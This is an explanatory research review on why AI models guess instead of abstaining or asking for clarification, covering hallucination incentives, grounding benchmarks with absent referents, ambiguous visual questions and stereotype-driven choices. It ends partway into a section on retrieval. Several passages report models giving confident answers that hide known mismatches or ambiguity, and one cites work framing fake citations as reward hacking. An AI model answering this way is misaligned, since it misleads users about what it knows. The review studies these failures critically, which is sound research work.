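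The mathematics is sound, but the claim that scoring made today's models guess rests mostly on argument. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, architectures and training methods that raise benchmark scores, and that this favours models that guess. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's own summary, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk from December 2025, called the work he had co-written "entirely theoretical". The later test with four models shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that reduces errors. Testing whether scoring made models guess would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

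*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the structure of the models and that incentives affect only how it appears. It cites earlier work by the same team in which a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, kept hallucinating after the incentives were removed and stopped only when an external system was added. This doesn't settle the matter, because Kalai and colleagues' pretraining result also predicts errors from a base model that no exam has influenced.

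*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes a stronger claim, citing a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the truth as hallucination, so "I don't know" seems to count whenever an answer exists. Kalai and colleagues offer as a counterexample a program that answers only from a fixed list or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program would never make anything up, though it would be a poor assistant.

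*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises an objection that is more relevant to forced choices. Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't empirically distinguish wrong answers a model gives because it can't find the right one from those it gives because training rewarded it for not abstaining. The study therefore compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both, but the honest replies to them differ. A similar experiment for the robot could compare a counter where the only red mug is almost completely hidden with a counter that has no red mug.

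### What human raters reward

After pretraining, developers commonly ask people which of two responses is better. They train a *reward model* to predict these judgments, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. If raters prefer "here is the mug" to "which mug do you mean?", the language model will learn to ask clarifying questions less often.

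Su and Cardie (2026) argue in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models rarely ask for clarification because they learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it doesn't bring a high reward. The two researchers put 1,000 questions to ten models. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous in the way that "Who played Annie?" is, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When the models had no supporting documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 asked on 0.3%.

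Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, because they neither changed the training nor asked people to rate the responses. They told the models to answer directly, which could account for much of the result, and the scoring argument would also predict low rates of asking.

The evidence others cite concerns somewhat different preferences. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* refers to findings that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, but a clarifying question such as "Which mug?" neither agrees nor disagrees with the user. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. That could discourage a model from saying "I'm not sure, but perhaps the left one", but it is less clear that it would discourage "The one by the kettle or the one by the sink?", which sounds confident.

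A direct test would show raters the photograph with three red mugs and ask whether they prefer a box around one mug or a short, well-phrased question. The photograph with one red mug would serve as a control, since raters should prefer the box there. The results could depend on how much of the interaction raters see. Someone who judges a single reply notices the delay that a question causes but never sees the robot bring the wrong mug, so they might mark the question down even if they would want the robot to ask in a real kitchen.

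Training on human feedback encourages guessing, but Kalai and colleagues note that it has also reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but they matched less well afterwards. If training had a similar effect on grounding, it might turn an even split among three mugs into 90%, 5% and 5%. Two random samples would then agree about four times in five, so answering twice would miss most of the ambiguity.

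## How often do models locate something that is not there?

To measure how often models make this error, researchers need a test that includes requests for things that are not there, so that "none" is sometimes the right answer. Grounding datasets had almost no such requests until 2023. Since then, models have rejected between none and well over half of them, depending on the model and how researchers wrote the requests.

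### The first expressions without a target

Two datasets from 2023 added expressions that match nothing in the picture. Both are for *segmentation*, a form of grounding in which the model marks the referent's exact pixels (a *mask*) instead of drawing a box around it.

Liu, Ding and Jiang (2023), in *GRES*, built the first dataset, gRefCOCO, on RefCOCO's photographs. They found that, without restrictions, annotators wrote very simple expressions without a target, such as "dog" for many pictures that had no dog. They therefore required each expression to relate in some way to the picture. "The kid in blue" was acceptable for a photograph of children if none of them wore blue. Annotators who couldn't think of a suitable expression could borrow a misleading one from another photograph. *GREx* (2026) describes a newer version with 34,537 expressions without a target, slightly more than the original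 release had. They make up about 13% of the newer version's 259,859 expressions.

Liu and colleagues also introduced two scores. No-target accuracy is the share of expressions with no target for which the model correctly returns nothing. Target accuracy covers expressions that do have a target, and it drops when the model wrongly returns nothing.

The other dataset, Ref-ZOM, has 11,937 examples without a target, according to *Phrase-Instance Alignment for Generalized Referring Segmentation* (2024). *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) compared segmentation models on Ref-ZOM and found that existing ones still tended to output a mask when the target was absent.

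### One wrong detail in a long description

The 201 absent-referent requests in GroundingME are much harder to recognise as such than a request for "dog" in a picture without dogs. Li and colleagues took the pictures from SA-1B, a large collection of crowded, high-resolution photographs. Software drew boxes around the objects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a description of each one. Human annotators then corrected the descriptions, but deliberately introduced an error into those for the absent-referent items.

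The errors concern an object's appearance, one of its parts, writing on it, or its state, with about 50 items in each group. For example, one description is of a white cable in plastic packaging with a green price label that reads "180". No cable in the picture fits, because the description has the wrong text for the label.

Half of the benchmark's descriptions are at least 40 words long, so a single error can appear among many correct details. The pictures also contain many near matches, typically with at least seven objects in the same class as the one described.

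The prompt's instructions were to give at most one box, make sure that every detail of the description was accurate, and return a null value instead of coordinates if nothing matched. A model that drew a box around the wrong cable could therefore have returned null, unlike GoClick, whose output format doesn't allow "none" as an answer.

### Results for 25 models

Sixteen of the 25 models rejected none of the 201 requests for things that were not there. They included all six Qwen3-VL models, which range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, so making the model larger didn't help. The largest had the best overall score, 45.1%, which came entirely from locating 56% of the 804 objects that existed. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a score of zero, since a model that rejected even 1.5% of such requests would have had a 95% chance of rejecting at least one of the 201.

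Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate, at 7.0% (14 requests), but scored only 20.7% overall. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 6.0% of requests and scored 13.0% overall.

Li and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 out of the main comparison because they drew their boxes far from the correct positions. These models could still have been scored on rejections, which need no coordinates. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used software that let it crop and enlarge parts of the picture. It rejected 9.5% of the requests to locate something that was not in the picture, more than any of the 25 models, although it scored 12.4% overall.

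Poor visual perception doesn't fully explain the zeros. Another part of the benchmark asks models to tell similar objects apart using the same four kinds of detail, and Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right object there 70% of the time. It can evidently use many such details to decide which candidate fits best, but it doesn't reject the best candidate when a detail is wrong. It behaves like a matching model without a cut-off, even though it could have written "null".

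People can spot most requests for something that isn't there. In a check on 100 items, 51 of which had no referent, human annotators correctly accepted or rejected 91. The published percentages imply that they caught 45 of the 51 and wrongly rejected 3 of the other 49, if the paper swapped its precision and recall figures, as the arithmetic suggests. The comparison with models favours the humans, who only had to choose between two answers and didn't have to locate anything. Models tend to reject more often when the question is a plain yes or no.

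The wording of the prompt may matter too. Li and colleagues tried five prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, and its overall score varied by about 2 percentage points. That is a small change, but it amounts to about 20 items, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that produces some rejections.

### What reasoning before answering changes

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues switched this mode off for the main comparison and then tested seven models with it on.

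| Model | Overall, without reasoning | Overall, with reasoning | Rejected, without reasoning | Rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.1% | 49.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 42.6% | 46.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 46.9% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 35.7% | 39.2% | 0% | 5.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 32.1% | 34.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.0% | 34.3% | 0% | 4.5% |
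| MiMo-VL-7B | 18.6% | 24.1% | 0% | 5.0% |

Every model rejected some requests with reasoning on, but none reached 10%. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy on descriptions that depend on position or counting from 50% to 74%, but lowered its accuracy on tiny or partly hidden objects from 54% to 45%. Some of those new errors could be false rejections, but it's impossible to tell from the scores, because a null answer for an object that exists counts the same as a misplaced box.

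In another experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B answered each item 16 times at a temperature of 0.7. On average, it rejected 5.7% of the absent-referent requests. A judge model then compared the responses in pairs, keeping the one with the better reasoning until only one was left. When Qwen3-VL-235B was the judge, the rejection rate among the chosen responses rose to 15.9%.

The written reasoning accounted for part of this gain. When the same judge saw the picture and the final answers but not the reasoning, the rate was 11.0%. DeepSeek-R1, which can't see pictures, reached 15.4% by reading the reasoning. The text alone often gave good grounds for a rejection, and the judge had instructions to reward close attention to every detail in the request.

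A judge can only choose a rejection if at least one of the 16 responses contains one. If every response to every request had the same 5.7% chance of being a rejection, about 61% of requests (1 − 0.943¹⁶) would have at least one. The judge chose a rejection for only 15.9%. Either the rejections were concentrated on a few easier requests, or the judge often chose a box when a correct rejection was available.

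Two responses from Qwen3-VL-235B to the same request show how a model can notice that a child doesn't match a description and still draw a box around them. The request is to locate a young child with light hair, a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers. The picture shows a light-haired child in a white shirt, but the sleeves are short and the child is wearing blue shorts. In one response, the model lists these differences and returns null. In the other, it lists the same differences but suggests that whoever wrote the description made a mistake. It draws a box around this child because no other child in the picture has both light hair and a white shirt.

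### When a listener should forgive a wrong detail

Many people would give the second response in conversation. If a parent at a playground asks you to fetch the boy in black trousers, and the only boy there is in blue shorts, you'd probably fetch him. It could be unfair to mark a model down for being equally cooperative.

Donnellan's 1966 paper explains why such cooperation can be correct by distinguishing two uses of a description. In the *referential* use, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to help the listener find it. For example, someone at a party may ask who the man drinking a martini is when his glass holds water. The question is still about that man, and a listener can answer it. In the *attributive* use, the speaker means whatever fits the description, so if nothing fits, there is nothing the speaker meant.

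Donnellan applied this to orders as well. Suppose someone says "bring me the book on the table" and the only book is beside the table. If the speaker had a particular book in mind, this may well be it, and the listener can bring it and ask. But if the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on a valuable antique table and wants it removed, a book that was never on the table can't be the one they meant.

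It makes sense for the robot to overlook a wrong colour if the person probably saw a particular mug, only one mug comes close to the description, and a wording mistake is more likely than a missing mug. Suppose that, out of 100 requests for a red mug when the counter holds only an orange one, 80 come from people who misremembered the colour and 20 from people whose red mug is in the dishwasher. Bringing the orange mug is then right 80% of the time, but it would be right only 20% of the time if the numbers were reversed. The robot also needs to consider which detail is wrong. People often disagree about whether something is red or orange, but a different name on a medicine bottle usually means a different medicine.

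The model's guess about the child is partly defensible. Annotators made these requests by putting errors into descriptions of real objects, so the description probably began with that child. However, the model was instructed to make sure every detail was accurate and to return null if nothing matched. Those instructions come close to specifying the attributive use, so null is the right answer. Donnellan's listener also asks a question when bringing the book, whereas a bare box gives the user no sign that the sleeves and trousers are wrong, even when the model has just written about both.

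This defence can't explain most of GroundingME's results, because without written reasoning there is no sign that the models detected a mismatch and returned a box despite it. A fairer test of cooperation would accept a box that came with a warning, such as "this child is wearing blue shorts", and mark a box without one as wrong.

### Why rates differ between tests

*RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 requests whose target was absent and 5,000 whose target was present. A language model wrote the absent-target requests by making one plausible change to the description of a real object, such as "red" to "green", "cup" to "mug" or "on the left" to "on the right". Ten human annotators then corrected the benchmark. For absent-target requests, a response counted as correct if it gave no box or said that the target was absent.

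Among the general-purpose models with a clear result, the rejection rate ranged from 0.1% for MiMo-VL-7B to 28.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Grounding DINO, the detector, also rejected 0.1%. Newer models were not consistently better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor to Qwen2-VL-7B, rejected 3.1%, and Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 15.8%, although it was the best of all the models at locating objects that existed. Gao and colleagues give no rejection figure for GPT-5, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their overall averages count the missing figures as zeros, so it's unclear how these models behaved.

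The same models have very different rejection rates on other tests. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on gRefCOCO and on FineCops-Ref, a dataset whose makers changed either the description or the picture so that the two no longer matched. Ma and colleagues paired photographs with RefCOCOg expressions taken from other photographs, and counted any reply without a readable box as a rejection. The table shows the share of absent-referent requests that each model rejected. A dash means there is no figure.

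| Test | How the requests were made | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingME | Error added to a detailed description | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| RefBench-PRO | One change to a real object's description | 3.1% | 15.8% | – |
| RefCOCOg, edited by Li and colleagues | Short description changed | – | 30.5% | – |
| FineCops-Ref | Description or picture changed | 5.3% | – | 51.6% |
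| gRefCOCO | Related to the picture, or borrowed from another | 3–6% | – | 57–66% |
| RefCOCOg, swapped by Ma and colleagues | Description of something in another picture | 17% | 66% | – |

As one would expect, models do best on swapped expressions, which are descriptions taken from another photograph. The description may mention a giraffe when the new picture shows a kitchen, so no single candidate stands out. Editing a description of a real object, by contrast, guarantees that something in the picture almost fits.

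This can't be the whole explanation. FineCops-Ref also relies on edits, yet Qwen3-VL-235B rejected about half of its requests and none of GroundingME's. Some of FineCops-Ref's edits are easier to notice. In a sample that Yang and colleagues drew to match the dataset's mix of errors, 36% of the mismatches concerned the object itself, whereas GroundingME's errors change something about the object but not its type.

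The length of a description may also matter. Li and colleagues edited RefCOCOg descriptions, which average about eight words, to train and test rejection. Before that training, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 30.5% of the edited descriptions but none of GroundingME's. When one detail in a ten-detail request is wrong, the nearest object still matches the other nine, whereas one wrong detail in a two-detail request leaves half of it unmatched. But the two sets also differ in picture size, object size, and the number of similar objects, and these results don't show how much each factor contributes. An experiment could isolate the effect of length by adding correct details to the same request, one at a time, while keeping the picture and the error unchanged.

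The researchers' prompts also differed, so a gap between two rows of the table doesn't come only from the requests. Comparing Qwen models within a row is safer. On gRefCOCO, Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-4B, which rejected 70–77% of the absent-referent requests, more than the 235-billion-parameter model did. The smaller model's overall accuracy on the dataset was also higher.

Swapping can fail because the new picture may happen to contain something that fits the request. Both photographs could easily include a man in a blue shirt, for example. Ma and colleagues found that about a third of the swapped requests in a small set of their own, separate from the RefCOCOg test in the table, fit something in the new picture. The test would count any box a model returned for those requests as an error, even if the box was correct. Edits are less likely to have this problem if someone checks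 the new description against the whole picture.

A high rejection rate can also be misleading, since a model that answered "none" to everything would score 100%. InternVL3-8B rejected 21.3% of RefBench-PRO's requests for absent objects, more than Qwen3-VL-8B did, but its accuracy on objects that existed was 20.1%, compared with 71.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3-8B may be better at noticing mismatches, or it may fail to return a box more often. A test would also have to report how often models reject requests for objects that exist to distinguish between these explanations.

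### Models released in 2026

Rejection results for the frontier models released in 2026 are hard to find. *GroundingPI* (2026) tested Kimi-K3, a model with more than a trillion parameters, but used the RefCOCO datasets, where every expression has a target. Kimi-K3 scored between 82% and 89% at the usual overlap threshold, but these scores don't measure how it would respond if the target were missing. Most of the models with published rejection rates date from 2025 or earlier, so GroundingME's zeros are good evidence about that generation but weak evidence about the newest systems.

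## What do models do when several things fit?

When someone asks about a red mug and there are three, models usually describe one, most often a large or central one, instead of asking which one the person means or pointing out all three. Many of their answers don't indicate that there are others. Models can also pick a mug based on a stereotype.

### Three kinds of answer

The most detailed evidence comes from *RACQUET*, whose general part has 500 ambiguous questions about 373 real photographs. One researcher wrote the questions and the others checked them. Roughly half concern simple properties such as colour or clothing, and the questions generally require little visual skill. The writer also avoided questions whose answer would be the same for everything they could refer to, since a model could get those right without choosing.

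Testoni and colleagues give the example of "What color is the bus?", asked about a picture with one blue bus and two red ones. The photographs don't show which object the person means, so there is no correct answer to score responses against. The researchers therefore sorted the responses into three classes.

| Class | Example | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Which bus are you talking about?", or the colour of every bus | There are several buses |
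| Implicit | "The bus in the middle is blue" | Which bus the answer describes, and that there may be others |
| High risk | "The bus is red" | Nothing about other buses |

Llama 3 70B, a language model, did the sorting from the text of each question and answer, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators. Labels from a second model that could also see the photographs matched less well. Testoni and colleagues take this as further evidence that vision-language models struggle with ambiguous references.

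Four volunteers answered 25 of the questions, and 91 of their 100 responses were explicit. About half of those asked which object was meant, and half described several. The volunteers also answered 25 clear questions about the same pictures and simply described the right object every time, so they were reacting to the ambiguity rather than asking out of habit.

The eight models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o had the highest share of explicit responses, at 43.3%. More than 79% of the answers from LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat were high risk. Molmo 7B-D, a much smaller open model, had the lowest high-risk share, at 17.1%. Since no model exceeded 43.3% explicit responses, at least 39% of Molmo's answers must have been implicit. These answers described one object but said which one, so a user who meant a different bus could spot the mistake.

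In their explicit responses, the models always described several objects and never asked a clarifying question. Describing the objects is often more convenient than asking when there are two buses, but it would be tedious with nine.

These results come from answers at temperature zero. When Testoni and colleagues instead sampled ten answers per question at random, the explicit share was 48.8% for GPT-4o and 51.0% for Molmo 7B-D. Token selection therefore explains only a small part of the gap between models and people.

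The 43.3% figure comes from a 2024 model, but newer models still rarely ask for clarification. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom listed the candidates or asked a question when the situation called for it, though its scoring is stricter than *RACQUET*'s, so the rates can't be compared. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent open models almost never asked for clarification by default. Its test questions came from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025), which took clear questions and made them ambiguous.

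### Inviting a question, or asking for reasoning

One possible explanation is that models don't ask for more information unless the prompt invites them to. To test this, Testoni and colleagues added the sentence "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" after each question. Explicit responses became more common for GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, LLaVA-34B, but less common for Molmo 7B-D.

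For example, GPT-4o had answered "The backpack is blue" about a picture with two backpacks. When the user offered to give more information, it said there were two, one blue and one yellow. About another picture, it asked which of four people the user meant, but such questions remained very rare. Even with the offer, models mostly listed what they saw.

The invitation did not make the models needlessly cautious. On 50 similar but unambiguous questions, they neither asked for clarification nor described extra objects. Trying an invitation like this therefore has little downside, although it would have made things worse for Molmo.

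When GPT-4o was asked to reason step by step, its reasoning mentioned that there were several candidates in 69% of responses, but its final answers rarely did. Its final answers acknowledged the ambiguity much less often than when it answered directly. Among the three models in this experiment, Molmo had the highest share of final answers that acknowledged the ambiguity, at 16.1%.

When GPT-4o was asked, for example, for the colour of "the airplane's tail" in a picture of three aeroplanes, it first answered "blue", which was true only of the plane on the left. With step-by-step reasoning, it listed one blue tail and two red ones and noted that the question didn't specify a plane. It then chose the central plane as the most prominent and answered "red".

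The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it asked for reasoning "before providing the final answer", which suggests that there is exactly one answer. A fairer test would ask for "your reply" without specifying its form.

Users who read the reasoning about the aeroplanes learn the colour of all three tails, which is more than the direct answer tells them. If their app hides the reasoning, they get only one colour and are no better off than with the direct answer. Scoring final answers corresponds to this second case.

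### Which candidate wins

When a model describes only one object, its choice isn't random. Testoni and colleagues used SAM, a model that outlines objects, to find which object each implicit or high-risk answer from three models described. They checked whether that object was the largest candidate or the one closest to the centre of the picture.

| Model | Described the largest or most central candidate | Expected from a random choice |
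|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-34B | 76.1% | 51.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 76.6% | 49.5% |

The chance figures are high because either the largest object or the most central one counts. With three buses, a random choice succeeds one time in three if the largest bus is also the most central, and two times in three if it isn't.

If GPT-4o followed prominence in some answers and picked at random in the rest, it would have to follow prominence about 59% of the time to reach 77.5%, since random picks match prominence 44.5% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.445 ≈ 0.775). The same calculation gives 51% for LLaVA and 54% for Molmo. Under this assumption, prominence is a strong influence but leaves many choices unexplained. Testoni and colleagues didn't measure other kinds of prominence, such as being in the foreground.

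The method could exaggerate the effect somewhat. If two of three buses are red, "the bus is red" describes both, and SAM has to select one. If SAM tends to select large or central objects, that will add to the apparent preference. This is less of a problem for implicit answers, which identify a particular bus.

A second experiment removed the difference in prominence. Testoni and colleagues generated 45 images of two people who were similar in size and distance from the centre, and asked "What is the person wearing?" GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit responses in all but one case, and LLaVA did so about a quarter of the time. On 20 real photographs, cropped so that the two people were about equally prominent, GPT-4o's responses were all explicit, as were all but two of Molmo's, while LLaVA mostly gave high-risk answers.

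This suggests that GPT-4o and Molmo commit to one candidate mostly when it stands out. But the equal-prominence pictures also had only two candidates, and the question used the word "person". In the general dataset, both models gave mostly explicit responses to questions about a "person", but gave them about half as often when the question used a word such as "woman" or "kid". Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wording. Cropping one photograph in several ways while keeping the question the same would separate the effect of prominence from the effect of wording.

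### Is the prominent object a reasonable guess?

Answering about the most prominent thing can be sensible. If one bus fills the picture and two more are tiny in the background, a person who asks about "the bus" almost certainly means the big one. People expect each other to infer this, and a listener who asked "which bus?" would seem obtuse.

Jang and Kim's data support this when one object dominates. They asked annotators to choose between answering directly, listing the possibilities and asking for clarification. The majority preferred a direct answer in 48 of 50 cases when the picture had a single prominent object, and a list in 32 of 50 when it had two or three.

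*RACQUET*'s photographs are meant to be of the second kind. Its guidelines ruled out questions about an object that was notably more prominent than the others, and the largest candidate was supposed to be at most 50% bigger than the next. If that limit applies to area, a mug 122 pixels wide could still appear beside an identically shaped one 100 pixels wide. The models preferred large and central objects, which shows that such differences were enough to influence them.

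They had little influence on the volunteers, who gave explicit responses 91% of the time. This is good evidence that people wouldn't consider the larger bus an obvious choice in these pictures. However, the volunteers' instructions said that some questions might be hard to understand without context and that the conversation could continue. Both points encourage clarifying questions, and the models received neither in the main test. The 91% is a rough estimate, since there were only four volunteers and 25 ambiguous questions. The small sample can't explain a gap of almost 50 percentage points, but the instructions could account for part of it.

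The objection also doesn't excuse failing to tell the user which object the model guessed. A listener who guesses that you mean the nearest bus can say "the one in front is red", which takes only a few more words and lets you correct the guess. Implicit answers do this. On this view, the high-risk share is the better measure of bad conversational behaviour, and Molmo's 17.1% looks much better than the more than 79% for LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat.

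*RACQUET* doesn't show how often the prominent object would have been the right one, because its questions have no intended referent. A test could ask people to write questions about pictures and privately mark what they meant. Some of these questions would be ambiguous. In *IRIS* (2026), ten people wrote their own questions about the same 50 pictures, and two of the ten asked about a mug in a picture that showed two mugs. Choosing the larger mug would be a useful guess if people usually meant that one, but a model would gain nothing from its preference for large objects if they meant it only half the time.

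### When an adjective breaks the tie

The other part of *RACQUET*, RACQUET-Bias, makes the choice depend on a stereotype. It uses the 45 generated images of two equally prominent people. The two people differ in gender, ethnicity (one Black, one white) or wheelchair use, with 15 images for each difference. Each question, such as "What is the assertive person wearing?", uses an adjective that prior research links to one of the groups. Pairing each image with five or six adjectives gives 240 questions.

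All the adjectives are neutral or positive because negative ones triggered the models' safety refusals. A response is stereotypical if it describes the person who fits the stereotype, anti-stereotypical if it describes the other person, and explicit if it acknowledges the ambiguity. Human annotators classified every response from GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo 7B-D.

When asked what "the assertive person" was wearing, GPT-4o described one person's red T-shirt as if the picture showed who was assertive. Most responses were stereotypical, except Molmo's answers to the gender questions, which were almost evenly split between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical.

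When the question was about "the person", GPT-4o almost always described both people. Adding an adjective made it choose one, even though the pictures were the same and the adjective was supposed to provide no information about which person was meant. A description normally helps a listener tell things apart, so GPT-4o may treat "assertive" like "tall" and look for the person it fits best. The three-mug case would be similar if someone asked for "the nice mug" and the robot confidently brought the one with flowers on it.

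The evidence for stereotyping is weaker for ethnicity and disability than for gender, because most of the adjectives in those two categories are stereotypes of the same group. For ethnicity, five of the six ("assertive", "strong", "sporty", "rhythmic" and "social") count as stereotypes of Black people, and only "tidy" points the other way. A model that ignored the adjective and always described the Black person would score 83% stereotypical. For disability, a model that always described the wheelchair user would score 80%, and it might do so just because a wheelchair is easy to notice. The gender adjectives are more balanced, with two stereotypes of women ("sweet" and "emotional") and three of men ("assertive", "rational" and "protective"), so a model that always chose the man would score only 60%.

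Parrish and colleagues' 2022 benchmark *BBQ*, the source of the three categories, avoids this problem. It gives language models short texts about two people and asks a question that the text often doesn't settle. It pairs each question with its opposite, such as who was and who wasn't comfortable using a phone, so a model that always names the same person will match the stereotype on one question and contradict it on the other. *BBQ* also has "unknown" as an answer option, which a model only has to select, whereas in RACQUET-Bias it has to point out the ambiguity unprompted.

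Testoni and colleagues also repeated the gender questions with their 20 real photographs and found similar patterns, so the generated images are probably not the cause. They didn't collect human responses for this part, so the study doesn't show whether people would also treat the adjective as a clue. They argue, reasonably, that a model shouldn't rely on stereotypes even if people do.

### Guessing about one person

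Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) describe a related experiment with only one figure per picture in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations and discarded any with visible signs of gender. As with the request in the dark kitchen, a question about the person's gender can't be settled from what is visible.

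When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked four open models what the person was doing, three almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male. The researchers then asked each model to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. The table gives the share of "male" answers for some of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
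|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Librarian | 85% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

These models mostly called hairdressers and babysitters male, even though both jobs are stereotypically female, so a general assumption that people are male seems to outweigh the stereotype. It doesn't always, since all four models called most makeup artists female. None of them called most workers female in a mostly male occupation.

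Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal representation of each patch of the picture with lists of male and female words and recorded which were closer. For hairdressers, florists and some other occupations, the representations were closer to the female words in the middle layers of the network. This lean weakened sharply or reversed near the output, where the model answered "male". A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern begins in pretraining.

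This measure shows which words a representation resembles, but that resemblance may not affect the answer. Two further experiments provide some evidence that it does. Removing a gender direction from the representations reduced the share of "female" answers. Adding a female direction changed a "male" answer to "female", while adding a random direction did not.

The prompt forced a guess, so the results reveal a default that mostly didn't appear when the models were free to answer differently. They also show that a tie-breaker can work against the stereotype a request brings to mind, so testing only for stereotypes could miss it. They don't show which of two visible people a model would choose.

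### Recognising ambiguity and finding every candidate

To list the candidates, a model has to recognise that a question is ambiguous and find everything it could refer to. Chen, Tseng and colleagues tested these abilities separately in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025). Their dataset has 5,500 questions about pictures, of which 2,437 are ambiguous, and outlines every region that each question could be about. An ambiguous question typically has three such regions.

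Some questions came from blind people asking about photographs they had taken. Chen and colleagues note that a blind person who asks "What is the cleaning product?" with two bottles in view could end up washing their dishes with window cleaner. Among the ambiguous questions from this source, 89% were vague, such as "What is this?", which could refer to different kinds of object. In the other main sources, the usual cause of ambiguity was several objects of the same kind, like the three mugs.

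Chen and colleagues found ambiguity in 165 of the 4,440 questions they took from existing datasets, or about 4%. That rate is only a loose guide to everyday use, because many of the questions came from people told to make up something that would "stump a robot".

For the recognition task, four models had to label each question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". Since about 56% of the questions are unambiguous, a model that always answered "unambiguous" would be correct about 56% of the time.

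| Model | Accuracy, basic prompt | Share labelled ambiguous, basic prompt | Best accuracy with any of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 63.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 79.1% | 65.5% |
| InternVL2-76B | 55.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| Molmo-7B | 38.5% | 99.5% | 56.9% |

Only GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better than the constant answer. Molmo became far less likely to call everything ambiguous when asked to reason step by step, but its accuracy rose only to about the level of the constant answer. Giving the models two worked examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 60.0%. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a model "is this ambiguous?", because the reply may mostly reflect the model's bias toward one label.

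The second task was to outline every region the question could be about. Chen and colleagues scored it with mean average precision, which rewards a system for outlining each region separately and penalises extra outlines. The best system, which used Molmo to point at the candidates and SAM to outline them, scored 24.3 out of 100.

GLaMM, a model built to outline what a phrase describes, scored at most 13.2. It consistently drew one outline, though it can draw several. Having GPT-4o first describe the candidates raised the best score only to 14.2, because the number of descriptions often didn't match the number of regions. All the systems tended to do worse as the number of candidates grew, and nearly all did best on pictures with a single prominent object.

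The scores underestimate how well Molmo finds the candidates, because SAM caused some of the errors. In one picture, Molmo pointed at a duck and SAM outlined only its leg. A robot asking "this mug, or that one?" needs only a point on each mug, not an exact outline, so counting how many candidates Molmo pointed at would be a better test for that purpose.

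## Do retrieved documents make forced answers more likely?

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A matching model returns the top passages even when none of them answers the question, and a generative model then tends to answer from whatever it receives. When researchers compared models with and without search, most models abstained only slightly less often with it. The risk of a forced answer is much greater when the passages contain something that looks like an answer.

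### "Who played Annie?" in two steps

Suppose a user asks "Who played Annie?", which has different right answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. If the search returns five passages about the 2014 film, they all name the same actress, and nothing in them shows the language model that the question is ambiguous. If the passages cover all three films, the model has the information to list three actresses, but it may still name only the one in the top passage.

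The user might instead ask who played Annie in the 2008 film, though there wasn't one. The search still returns five passages, probably about the real films. Every passage mentions Annie, a film and an actress, and the model has to detect that the year in the question is wrong.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with a search tool often answer from the snippets in the search results without opening the pages. A snippet that names one actress is less likely than the full article to mention the other films.

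Su and Cardie, whose test included the Annie question, found that models asked for clarification even less often when they had supporting documents.

### What searching changed in nine models

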